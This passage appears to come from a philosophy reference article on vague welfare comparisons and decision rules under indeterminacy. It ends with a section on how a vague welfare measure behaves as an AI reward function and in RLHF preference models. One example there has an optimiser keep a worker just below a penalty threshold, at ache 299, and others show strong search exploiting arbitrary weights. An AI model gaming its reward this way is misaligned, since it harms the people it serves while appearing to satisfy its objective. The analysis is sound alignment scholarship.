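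But changing direction need not involve leakage. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason in favour of something by committing to it. If Mara commits to a year with her friends, that may make A better for her than B, and perhaps better than A+ was before she committed. If so, her options have changed in value, and defenders of vagueness can agree that she did nothing wrong. The disagreement is about "drifting", Chang's term for choosing an option for reasons that already exist, without such a commitment.

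Leakage through drifting is less clearly harmless. Neither an easy year with a pleasure score of 9.6 nor one with a score of 5.9 is determinately better or worse than the course. If every easy year in this range is on a par with the course, Mara could drift from the first year to the course and then to the second year. She would lose more than a third of the pleasure and gain nothing, yet nobody could say that she had gone wrong. Chang limits leakage to options that are on a par, so she could reply that parity covers a narrower range. But drifting across that range would still lose Mara some pleasure for no benefit. This leaves open how Mara *should* choose when it is indeterminate which option is better.

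### Spectrum arguments

Vagueness may also help with a puzzle about long series of comparisons. Thomas asks us to imagine an ecstatic pleasure. A pleasure twice as long and only slightly less intense would be better. One twice as long again, and slightly less intense again, would be better still. If we continue, we reach a pleasure that is extremely long but barely noticeable. "Better than" seems to be transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the barely noticeable pleasure must be better than the ecstatic one, which many people find hard to believe. A similar argument implies that a trace of stiffness in the wrist, if it lasted long enough, would be worse than a day of agony.

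Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels conclude that "better than" is not transitive. This conclusion is drastic because most of our reasoning about value relies on transitivity. Thomas offers a less drastic alternative by constructing a spectrum argument that clearly depends on vagueness.

He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose a series of pleasures runs from intensity level 100 down to level 10. The first lasts one hour, and each later pleasure is one level less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long. "Ecstatic" is vague, and its cutoff can admissibly be set at any whole number from 70 to 80.

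If we draw the line for ecstasy at level 75, pleasures at that level and above are ecstatic and the rest are not. Between ecstatic pleasures, each step succeeds because the later pleasure is ecstatic for twice as long and has a greater total intensity. Between pleasures below the line, each step succeeds because the later pleasure has a greater total intensity and neither is ecstatic. Only the step from level 75 to level 74 fails, because it goes from an ecstatic pleasure to one that is not. Wherever we draw the line, exactly one of the ninety steps fails. No step fails on more than one of the eleven lines, so for each step it is true or nearly true that the later pleasure outdoes the earlier one. But the last pleasure does not outdo the first on any line, since it is never ecstatic.

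Thomas thinks this explains why the premises are so convincing. A short argument from nearly true premises is usually reliable, but small shortfalls add up over many premises. Here each of the eleven steps is false on one line in eleven, which is enough to make the conclusion false on every line.

Parfit and Rachels objected that spectrum arguments are unlike the sorites because each step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum is supposed to make things better. Thomas answers that each step in his series is also supposed to be an improvement, and yet vagueness is clearly responsible for the problem. He also shows how to turn any spectrum argument into a sorites. An intensity is "super" if, for every pleasure at the highest intensity, some pleasure at this intensity would be better. The second-highest intensity seems to be super, and if one intensity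 is super, the next one down seems to be super too. These premises imply that a barely noticeable intensity is super.

Temkin objects that the series moves in the wrong direction. In a sorites about ecstasy, the pleasures become less intense until they are no longer ecstatic, whereas in a spectrum they supposedly get better and better until they are no longer better than the first. Thomas replies that on the vagueness view it is sometimes indeterminate whether the next pleasure is better. The number of admissible lines on which a pleasure is better than the first gradually falls along the series.

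The vagueness view can also help people who believe in parity. They can block the argument by saying that at some step the next pleasure is only on a par with the one before. But they still need to explain why the next pleasure seemed *better*, and it would help if that were nearly true.

Vague weights are not enough to block every spectrum argument. Suppose the only admissible measures of a pleasure are intensity times duration and intensity squared times duration. A barely noticeable pleasure that lasts long enough is better than an ecstatic one on both measures, so the unwelcome conclusion is determinately true. We avoid this conclusion only if every admissible measure includes some point at which a slightly less intense pleasure can't make up for the difference, however long it lasts. Thomas doesn't claim that the best theory of pleasure is like this, but his case shows that if it is,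 we don't have to say where that point is, only accept that there is one.

### What every admissible measure agrees on

A comparison of welfare is determinate if it comes out the same on every admissible measure. More comparisons meet this standard than we might expect from the ranges of possible scores, because we have to compare the options using the same measure for both. Depending on the weight given to pleasure, A scores between 5.2 and 6.8, and A+ between 5.35 and 7.15. These ranges overlap, but A scores 6.8 only if pleasure has a weight of 0.7, and on that weight A+ scores 7.15.

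Differences in welfare can also be determinate, at least within limits. Moving from C to A raises Mara's welfare by 4*w*, which is at least 1.2 and at most 2.8. It is also determinate that either A or B is best or the two are tied for best, so Mara can rule out C without deciding between A and B.

Comparisons between people are harder. Suppose Mara has A+ and her sister has A. If the same weight applies to both of them, Mara is determinately better off. But pleasure might have a weight of 0.3 in Mara's life and 0.7 in her sister's, who cares about it much more. Mara would then have 5.35 and her sister 6.8. If we allow the weights to differ between people, it is indeterminate who is better off, even though Mara has more pleasure and as much life satisfaction.

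The limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are also too exact, and some determinate comparisons depend on exactly where the limits fall. An easy year with a pleasure score of 9.7 is better than B on every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, but not on a weight of 0.29. If it is unclear whether 0.29 is admissible, it is unclear whether that year is determinately better than B. But A+ is better than A, and A and B are both better than C, on any weight between 0 and 1. Mara can be sure of these comparisons without knowing exactly which weights are admissible, as long as pleasure and life satisfaction both count for something.

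## How should an agent choose when the best option is indeterminate?

Mara has to decide by Friday between the easy job with friends (A) and the demanding course (B). She knows all the relevant facts about both years, but it is indeterminate which would be better for her, because A is better only if pleasure has a weight above 0.4, and the admissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. She still has to either accept the job or refuse it, since no borderline response is available to her.

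### Not knowing which option is best

In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), J. Robert G. Williams contrasts choosing without knowing which option is best with choosing when there is no fact about which is best. Suppose you may have promised Mary at a party to vote for her as party president, and you now prefer Fred's policies. If you have forgotten what you said, you can ask someone who was there. But suppose you remember every word, and your words were so ambiguous and you were so drunk that it is borderline whether you promised. A witness can't help you because you already have all the facts a witness could supply.

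Inquiry can remove ignorance but not indeterminacy, so whether it is worth an agent's time and money depends on which she faces. Suppose there were a fact about how much pleasure matters to Mara's welfare, and she thought every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. She would choose A unless she learned more. If she consulted an expert who knew the weight, there would be a one in four chance of learning that it was below 0.4, in which case she would gain 0.25 units on average by switching to B. The advice would be worth about 0.06 units to her. If the weight is indeterminate, there is no fact for an expert to know, so Mara has no reason to delay her decision in the hope of finding out.

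If the weight is exact but hidden, as epistemicists think, Mara still can't find out what it is, and experts can't help her either. But she can sensibly wonder what the weight is, hope it is high, and assign probabilities to its possible values. These attitudes seem out of place in someone who knows there is no fact of the matter.

Having probabilities makes a large difference to how an agent chooses. Williams shows this in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) with a machine that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen called the Cabinet. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter the machine, which will change him so drastically that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would use up the money for his last few parties but make Omega rich. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing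 is worth 10. If Omega is someone else, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90. If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to calculate an average with.

### Four rules

Philosophers have proposed several rules, and Mara's choice between A and B is too simple to distinguish all of them. Suppose she could also combine a dull job with a part-time course (D), which has a pleasure score of 6.4 and a satisfaction score of 4.9. If the weight of pleasure is *w*, D's total score is 4.9 + 1.5*w*. A is better than D if *w* is above 0.36, and B is better than D if *w* is below 0.44. So at least one of A and B is better than D at any given weight, but neither is better at all weights. The table shows what Mara may choose under each rule, where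 A+ is again the easy job with the better office.

| Rule | A or B | A+ or B | A, B or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any option that is best on some admissible weight | either | either | A or B |
| Choose any option that no rival determinately beats | either | either | any |
| Choose the option with the highest average | A | A+ | A |
| Choose the option with the highest worst score | B | A+ | D |

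If A, A+ and B are all available, every rule excludes A, because A+ is determinately better.

Brian Weatherson calls the rule in the top row "Caprice". Williams applies it to indeterminacy and defends it by asking who could criticise Mara. If she chooses B, a critic who says she should have chosen A must assume that the weight is above 0.4, which is no better supported than the assumption she acted on. A critic who makes no assumption about the weight has no grounds for complaint. If she chooses D, however, even that critic can say that a better option was available, but not which.

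Williams also explores supplementing Caprice with "Randomize", under which an agent's chance of choosing an option should match the proportion of precisifications on which it is best. If equal stretches of the range count equally, Mara should have a 75 per cent chance of choosing A over B, and about an 84 per cent chance of choosing A+ over B.

Caprice forbids compromise. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, and a doctor can give him an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, because the expensive one is best if the patient is alive and no treatment is best if he is dead. The cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge if the doctor simply didn't know whether the patient was alive. Caprice also forbids Alpha to let a coin decide whether he invests, even though he may choose at random himself, which gives the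 same chances of the same results. Williams finds this bias towards first-person choice puzzling but sees no argument that it is a mistake.

The rule in the second row permits both compromises and coin flips. The economist Amartya Sen calls an option "maximal" if no alternative is better, and has argued that rational choice need not require more than maximality. The rule needs only comparisons between pairs of options, so people who believe in parity or incomparability can accept it without believing in precisifications. They may not be persuaded by the neutral critic's complaint about D, since no single alternative is determinately better than D.

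Both permissive rules seem too lenient in another of Williams's examples. You have promised a bowerbird something blue, and you can bring either a blue plastic spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. Surely you should bring the spoon. But both rules permit the fork, because the two are equally good if "blue" covers the fork. The fork is then among the best options on some precisification, and the spoon does not determinately beat it. One could add a rule against choosing an option when a rival is at least as good on every precisification and better on some. Williams instead says that both choices are permissible, but a good agent takes the spoon because that is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

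### Averages and worst cases

Averaging is the natural rule for an epistemicist, who can treat the admissible weights as possibilities about a hidden fact. Some people who place vagueness in the world could use it too. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, for example, think we can be uncertain in the ordinary way about an indeterminate future. On average A scores 6 and B 5.5, so Mara should choose A.

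The calculation requires a decision about how much each part of the range counts. Someone who counted weights near 0.3 most heavily would conclude that B was better. It also requires units that mean the same on every precisification. Suppose only the weights 0.3 and 0.7 are admissible, and they count equally. B is better by 0.5 at 0.3 and A is better by 1.5 at 0.7, so A wins. If we multiply all the scores at 0.3 by four, B's lead there becomes 2 and B wins, although the ranking at each weight is the same as before. The meaning of "welfare" doesn't seem to determine how much each weight counts or which units to use.

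Even an epistemicist may not be entitled to average an act's value over the possibilities. Williams thinks that agents should allow for uncertainty about ordinary facts but not about values. Suppose one act is worth 0.8, and a second is worth 1 if a borderline condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the two possibilities are equally likely, averaging makes the second act worth 0.5, so the agent should prefer the first. If averaging isn't allowed, the second act is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent cannot know which act to choose. Williams is inclined to think that indeterminacy in moral principles produces the same kind of uncertainty as ordinary facts do, but he knows of no compelling argument either way. The question of how much pleasure counts towards welfare seems to be more about value than the question of whether someone has made a promise.

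A degree theorist may prefer to choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree, and Williams thinks this is the most promising rule for people who reject classical logic. This rule requires bringing the spoon. But like Randomize, it ignores how much is at stake. An option that is slightly better on 60 per cent of the precisifications and disastrous on the rest is permissible to a higher degree than its rival.

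Choosing the option whose lowest score across precisifications is highest needs no probabilities, though it also compares scores across precisifications. A is worth at least 5.2, B at least 5.3, and D and A+ at least 5.35 each. Isaac Levi defended a more restricted rule for people with indeterminate probabilities, which first excludes options that are not best on any admissible view and then compares the worst cases of the rest. His rule would therefore exclude D and choose B over A. The unrestricted rule also fails when you can bring the bowerbird only the borderline fork or a red knife, because it doesn't favor the fork, which is clearly the better choice. Both would break the promise on the strictest reading of "blue", so their worst cases are equal.

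### Take the sugar

The rules need more detail when options also involve ordinary chances. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a problem for people who have no preference between two things, even after one of them is slightly improved. In a version for Mara, the first of two envelopes contains A and the second contains B if a fair coin lands heads, and the contents are swapped if it lands tails. Someone then adds half a point of pleasure to whatever is in the first envelope. Must Mara choose the first envelope?

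It seems that she must take the first envelope, because on any weight *w* it is worth 5 + 2*w* on average and the second is worth 5 + 1.5*w*. But she also knows that after heads she would be comparing A+ with B, and after tails an improved B with A, and that in both cases it is indeterminate which is better. If she would be free to take either envelope after seeing how the coin landed, it is unclear why she isn't free to do so now.

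Hare favours taking the sweetened option. His view, "prospectism", permits choosing an option if it has the highest expected value on some consistent way of filling the gaps in one's preferences. This is Caprice applied to prospects rather than outcomes, and the first envelope is better however Mara fills the gaps. The opposing argument relies on the assumption that she should defer to what she would think if she knew more. But if she saw how the coin had landed, she would learn only that the better prospect had led to an outcome that is not determinately better, and it is unclear why this should make the prospects equally acceptable beforehand. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, argues that the problem is more general, because no decision theory for people with ambivalent preferences can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints. If so, we can't expect to find a rule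 without counterintuitive consequences.

### Swapping into a loss

The permissive rules also allow normative leakage. If Mara has A+, she may swap it for B, which is better than A+ on weights below 4/11, and then swap B for A, which is better than B on weights above 0.4. The two swaps leave her between 0.15 and 0.35 units worse off, depending on the weight.

If Mara followed Randomize separately for each swap, she would make both about 12 per cent of the time. Alpha can lose in the same way. He invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract for half his money. If Alpha accepts, he can have a mediocre party instead of the good one he could have had by refusing at the start, which is worse for him whether or not he is Omega. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, raises this kind of objection against Hare. The pump is "weak" because the theory permits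 the loss without requiring it. Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, proposes a refinement meant to escape the objection.

If Mara averaged or guarded against the worst, she would keep A+ and so would not lose. The permissive rules need a further restriction to protect her in the same way.

### Choosing in view of past choices

One reply is that Mara should assess whole sequences of choices. Two acts can each be permissible alone but not together, as when a person may date either of two people but not both. Weatherson's version of Caprice requires a whole sequence to be best on a single precisification, which rules out swapping A+ for B and then B for A.

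The drawback is that Mara can no longer use the rule to decide what to do now. Swapping A+ for B could start a good sequence or a bad one, depending on what she does later. She could avoid this problem by choosing a complete plan for every situation that might arise, but nobody can make such a plan. When she gives up A+, she may not know that anyone will later offer her A.

Williams therefore considers a rule that the agent can apply one choice at a time. She keeps a list of the admissible weights and, after each choice, crosses out those on which the choice was a mistake. When she swaps A+ for B, she crosses out every weight above 4/11. B is better than A on all the weights that remain, so she must refuse the second swap.

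This makes what a person may do depend on her past choices. Suppose Mara's sister also has B and now receives the same offer of A, but never had A+. She has the same evidence and values as Mara, and the two years would be the same for her. The sister may accept the offer and Mara may not, only because of the choice Mara made yesterday. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss denies that rationality includes any norms that essentially concern how a person's states at different times fit together, and she objects to Williams's theory. People who agree with her can say that what Mara should do today depends only on how things are with her today. They then have to accept that Mara can lose something without ever choosing irrationally, or find a better rule for single choices.

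### Holding to one precisification

The crossed-out weights would seem less arbitrary if Mara had come to believe that they were wrong. Williams calls this "mind-making". When Mara swaps A+ for B, she judges how little pleasure counts, and she later acts on that judgement. Her sister has made no such judgement, which explains why they may choose differently.

A puzzle from Adam Elga partly led Williams to this view. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to decide five minutes later. This looks like free money. But if Alpha expects to choose at random, waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega, whereas investing now is worth 100. If he is not Omega, waiting is worth −94 and refusing now is worth −90. Waiting is therefore not best on either precisification, and Caprice forbids it. Suppose instead that Alpha is sure he will act rationally. If he is Omega, acting rationally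 later means investing, so waiting is worth 101. If he is not, it means refusing, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then best on both precisifications, so he should wait.

Awkwardly, this solution implies that Alpha is certain on each precisification what he will do, even though he knows there is an even chance he will invest later. It is also unclear how his choice could justify a new belief. Elga objects to a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty because people would be changing their minds without having learned anything relevant. Williams replies that if Alpha assumes he acts rationally, he can infer from having invested that investing was rational. But Alpha knows that he picked arbitrarily and could just as easily have refused, so it is hard to see how his choice could be evidence about how much pleasure matters in Mara's life.

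Williams accepts that the judgement is groundless, and thinks this explains why such choices are uncomfortable. Mara may now believe she chose well, but she knows that the way she decided could easily have led to what she now regards as a mistake. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, he argues that choices between conflicting values have the same main features as choices under indeterminacy in which no values conflict. The resolution also has no set end. If Mara must stick to it, a judgement she made for no reason at twenty-five could still bind her at fifty, which seems a heavy burden to accept to avoid a small loss. If she may abandon it whenever she likes, it does not prevent the loss.

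### Are the rules themselves vague?

Under the normative principle Caprice, Mara may choose any option that is best on some admissible weight, but "admissible" is vague. An easy year with a pleasure score of 9.7 is better than B unless weights slightly below 0.3 are admissible. If it is borderline whether they are, it is also borderline whether B is best on some admissible weight. Then, by the earlier result about two-way laws, it is borderline whether Mara may choose B, provided it is determinate that she may choose all and only the options that are best on some admissible weight.

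The other rules depend on the limits too. Guarding against the worst favours A+ over B if the lowest admissible weight is 0.3, but favours B if it is 0.28. Averaging is usually less sensitive to small changes in the limits, but they can still change its ranking. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, an easy year with a pleasure score of 7 ties with B. Raising the upper limit to 0.71 makes the easy year better, and lowering it to 0.69 makes B better.

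Mara might apply Caprice to itself and do whatever is not determinately forbidden. This would allow her to choose B over the year with a pleasure score of 9.7. But because of higher-order vagueness, it will be borderline whether choosing B over some somewhat better easy year is determinately forbidden. Each new application makes the rule more lenient and moves the borderline cases elsewhere.

One could try to prevent this by specifying in the principles about value how borderline cases count. Williams imagines a bowerbird for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it. The bird can make one blue thing or two borderline blue things. Suppose the rule counts a thing only if it is true that it is blue. If borderline claims are not true, the two borderline things add nothing, and the bird should make the blue one. If borderline claims are both true and false, the two things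 add 2. On a degree theory, two things that are each blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2. It is determinate what the bird should do in each of these cases. But Williams notes that this strategy doesn't extend naturally to weighing different values against each other, which is Mara's problem, and that it may be vague what counts as borderline.

Susanna Rinard's decision theory for imprecise beliefs suggests a simpler response. As Williams applies it, when what one should do differs between precisifications, it is indeterminate what one should do. This response has no special rule for indeterminate cases, so it adds no new antecedent that could be vague. The drawback is that Mara still doesn't know how to choose when it is indeterminate what she should do.

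Mara can often act without knowing where the limits are. Caprice permits her to choose the year with a pleasure score of 9.7 however we draw the limits around the range from 0.3 to 0.7, but it permits B only if they extend below about 0.299. She has reason to take the year that is clearly permissible, just as she should bring the bowerbird the spoon. She also has much more to lose by choosing B, which is better by less than 0.06 units at a weight of 0.29 and worse by about 2.7 at 0.7. This advice doesn't help her when the choice is between A and B, since both are then clearly permissible under Caprice.

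## What happens when a vague welfare measure becomes a reward function?

Suppose Mara asks an AI system to plan her next year. Developers often train such systems with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, so that the system tends to choose whatever has the highest number. To make the system serve Mara's welfare, its designer has to express it as a number, but the weight of pleasure can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The designer chooses 0.5. The easy job with friends (A) then scores 6, the demanding course (B) scores 5.5, and staying where she is (C) scores 4.

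It is indeterminate whether A or B is better for Mara. But the reward function gives each option a single number, so it must either rank one above the other or rank them equally, and it ranks A above B. Nothing in the scores distinguishes this ranking from the ranking of A above C, which holds on every admissible weight.

### The completeness assumption

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated what became known as the reward hypothesis. It says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries between histories. If X ≽ Y means that X ranks at least as high as Y, their first axiom is completeness:

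for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X

The next three axioms, like this one, come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. They require that the ranking contain no cycles, that mixing two options with the same third option not change their order, and that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two be equally good. Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be expressed as a reward function that depends only on the latest step.

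Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to have no ranking of them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a reward function can encode a goal only if the goal leaves no options incomparable.

Whether this rules out a reward function for Mara's welfare depends on why A and B are hard to compare. If determinately neither is at least as good as the other (hard incommensurability), completeness is false and no reward function expresses her welfare. If the difficulty is only vagueness, completeness holds on every admissible weight. It is then determinate that some reward function expresses Mara's welfare, but no particular function determinately does. In that case, a designer who enters 0.5 makes no false assumption about the structure of welfare, but the concept gives her no reason to choose 0.5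 over nearby admissible weights.

The numbers can't supply a reason either. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it represents. So a designer who keeps a separate reward function for each weight has the same trouble finding common units that Mara had when she tried to average.

### Searching for high scores

An arbitrary weight does little harm while A, B and C are the only options. If the system picks A and the weight should have been 0.3, Mara loses half a unit. But a capable system searches for options nobody listed. Suppose it finds a year of non-stop entertainment (E), which scores 16 for pleasure and 0 for satisfaction with her life.

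| Year | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A (8, 4) | 5.2 | 6 | 6.8 |
| B (5, 6) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| E (16, 0) | 4.8 | 8 | 11.2 |

With the weight at 0.5, E scores 8 and wins. At 0.3, it scores 4.8 and loses to both A and B. The reward function puts E two points above A and A two points above C, although only A's lead over C is determinate.

E isn't obviously a bad choice, since it beats both A and B at every weight above about 0.35, which is most of the range. But its score depends heavily on the weight. A year with pleasure *p* and satisfaction *s* scores *s* + *w*(*p* − *s*), so changing the weight *w* changes the score in proportion to the gap between *p* and *s*, which is 4 for A and 16 for E. A system that searches widely for a high score will often find lopsided options like E, whose rank depends most on the designer's arbitrary choice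 of weight.

The effect can be extreme. Suppose Mara could have any year in which pleasure and satisfaction add up to 16. At a weight of 0.5, all these years score 8. At 0.51 the best is (16, 0), with 8.16, and at 0.49 it is (0, 16), with the same score. The balanced year (8, 8) scores 8 on every admissible weight, but a system with the weight 0.51 chooses (16, 0) instead to gain 0.16. If the weight should have been 0.3, that choice lowers Mara's welfare by 3.2.

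This happens because giving up a unit of satisfaction always yields a unit of pleasure. If each further unit of pleasure required giving up more satisfaction than the last, search would do less damage. For example, if *p*² + *s*² could be at most 128, the best year at a weight of 0.5 would again be (8, 8), and at 0.51 it would be about (8.16, 7.84). So whether an arbitrary weight leads to an extreme result depends on the available trade-offs as well as the strength of the search.

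A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise whatever the weight. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that maximising such a sum can never reach some options on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any gain in one respect requires a loss in another. Mara's dull job with a part-time course is one example. It has more satisfaction than A and more pleasure than B, but A or B scores higher at every weight. The paper also objects that a sum lets a high score in one respect offset a severe failure in another, as E's pleasure offsets its complete lack of satisfaction.

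Thresholds create a related problem. Suppose Mara's employer sets deadlines with a system whose reward function adds a point for every page she types and subtracts a thousand whenever she has an ache numbered 300 or higher. The highest-scoring schedule may keep her at ache 299 all week. On many admissible readings of "suffering" she then suffers all week, yet the system incurs no penalty. A system that maximises output subject to a sharp line has an incentive to produce such borderline cases, which people who try not to make others suffer meet only now and then.

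### Learning the reward from comparisons

Developers of language models seldom write down a formula for what makes a response good. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley-Terry model as the canonical way to do so. On this model every option has a hidden reward *r*, and the probability that someone prefers option *i* to option *j* is

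P(*i* over *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) writes this objective as maximising the average of

log σ(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected one)

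where σ is the function that turns a reward gap into a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes nothing, and the fitted rewards have no natural zero.

Suppose many people compare Mara's options two at a time, including the easy job with the better office (A+). Half care a lot about pleasure and prefer both easy years to the course (B). The other half care less about pleasure and prefer the course to both. Everyone thinks the better office is an improvement, but 5 per cent press the wrong button when they compare A+ with A. A+ therefore beats A by 95 to 5, and each easy year splits 50 to 50 against B.

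No set of rewards can match these figures. The even splits require A+ and A to have the same reward as B, and so the same reward as each other, but the 95 to 5 split requires a gap of about 2.94 between them. The best fit is a compromise. If there are equally many comparisons of each kind, B ends up halfway between the other two by symmetry. Call the distance on either side *d*. At the best fit, an option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and for A+ that means

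σ(2*d*) + σ(*d*) = 0.95 + 0.5

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.66.

| Comparison | People's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model strictly ranks A+ above B and B above A, though nobody in the example puts B between the two easy years. A system that always picks the highest reward would recommend the course (B) over the job (A) to everyone. Once the job came with a better office (A+), the system would recommend the job to everyone instead.

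The size of the gaps is no more informative. If people compare A+ with A ten times as often as they make the other two comparisons, *d* rises to about 1.24, even though nobody has changed their mind. A gap reflects how reliably people agree, not how much better one option is. If 95 per cent prefer A+ to A and 95 per cent prefer A to C, each pair on its own gives a gap of 2.94, but A+ is better than A by at most 0.35 units of welfare, while A is better than C by at least 1.2.

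Even splits can have different causes. In the example, people disagree, but the same figures would result if everyone found A and B impossible to rank and chose at random, or if everyone thought them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that incommensurability is rarely distinguishable from equality or uncertainty in behavioural data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attributes this to how researchers collect the data. They make people state a preference between any two alternatives and do not let them answer that the two are incomparable. A perfectly rational person may then look less than fully rational, because her forced answers don't fit any single ranking.

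### Adding ties

One remedy is to let people call a comparison a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the standard Bradley-Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps, as if people had a clear preference. The paper switches to a version that adds ties as a third outcome, with a parameter *k* that makes ties more likely as it increases. With *k* set to 5, the reward gaps for tied pairs cluster near zero, while clear wins and losses keep large gaps.

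This works for videos that are about equally good, but indeterminacy has a different structure. Consider three easy years with pleasure scores of 7, 8 and 9 and the usual satisfaction score of 4. Each is determinately better than the one before, and none is determinately better or worse than the course. Suppose people report both improvements and call every comparison with the course a tie. Ignoring noise, a tie model predicts a tie when two rewards are less than some distance *t* apart. Each improvement must then raise the reward by at least *t*, so the best easy year must be at least 2*t* above the worst. But both of those years must be less than *t* from the course, and therefore less than 2*t* from each other. No set of rewards can fit these reports.

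*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that statisticians developed tie models for contests in which ties are a minority outcome and indicate that the players are nearly equal. In the paper's data, an evaluator may cite a feature as favouring one item or the other, or not cite it at all. Not citing a feature may mean that the items are alike in that respect, or only that the feature did not stand out. Someone who declines to rank A and B may likewise mean several things, so a single "tie" button loses information that a designer needs.

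### Giving the reward a spread

Other methods replace the single reward with a range of possible rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts them into mean-variance models, which give each response an average and a spread, categorical models, and ensembles of several reward models. It also shows that comparisons alone do not determine a model with bell-shaped reward distributions. For instance, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds two coarse quality labels as anchors to solve this, and reports clear improvements over other methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as a random quantity, and proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

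A spread of scores can reflect disagreement about a response or too little training data about it. But it represents indeterminacy poorly if each option has its own separate spread. Suppose we spread the weight evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. A model that treats the scores of A and A+ as independent gives A+ only about a 63 per cent chance of being better, because it doesn't account for the same weight applying to both.

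### Keeping several reward functions

An ensemble of reward functions can preserve people's disagreement about which responses are better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a small set, each scoring all the responses from one coherent point of view. Calibration means that, for any pair of responses, the share of reward functions that favour one matches the share of people who do. The method requires no information about who the people are or what groups they belong to. It then trains a separate language model on each reward function.

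Mara's case needs only two functions, one with a weight of 0.3 and one with a weight of 0.5. They split evenly on A versus B and on A+ versus B, and both rank A+ above A. The pair matches two of the three results exactly and misses the third by the 5 per cent who pressed the wrong button. It does much better than the Bradley-Terry model because each function corresponds to one way of making "welfare" precise.

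Still, the shares in the ensemble reflect how many people favour each precisification. If 90 per cent of people favoured a high weight for pleasure, 90 per cent of the ensemble would too, but that wouldn't make a high weight more correct than any other admissible weight. A designer could treat the ensemble's members as guesses about a hidden true reward and collect more data to choose between them. Or she could treat them as equally admissible, rely on what they agree about, and accept that no data will decide the rest. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so whether the ensemble represents uncertainty or indeterminacy depends on how she uses it.

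Another proposal is to give up on a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests payoffs that are lists of numbers, one for each of several possibly conflicting utilities, so that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. Without further restrictions, this leaves too many pairs unranked. Year A, at (8, 4), and a year at (4, 4.1) would count as incomparable because neither is higher in both places, yet A is better by more than one unit on every admissible weight. Pleasure and satisfaction have no exact exchange rate, but some rates are clearly wrong. Unlike a list of payoffs alone, a set of weights can exclude those rates.

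A set of weights has exact limits, and a system can search for options that exploit them. Suppose the designer lets the system choose an option without asking Mara only if that option beats its rivals at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. E fails this test. A year at (16, 1.3) passes by a hundredth of a point, since at 0.3 it scores 5.71 and the course scores 5.7. If the lower limit had been 0.29, the year would have failed. The designer has replaced an arbitrary weight with two arbitrary limits, and under strong search those limits can also affect which option the system chooses.

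### Eckersley's case against objective functions

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He has in mind autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal justice, and software that helps allocate doctors' time. His argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, several of which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved.

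One of these theorems combines four conditions that most people find hard to deny:

- Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Given a few well-off people and enough worse-off ones, it would be at least as good if everyone had the same welfare at a level in between.
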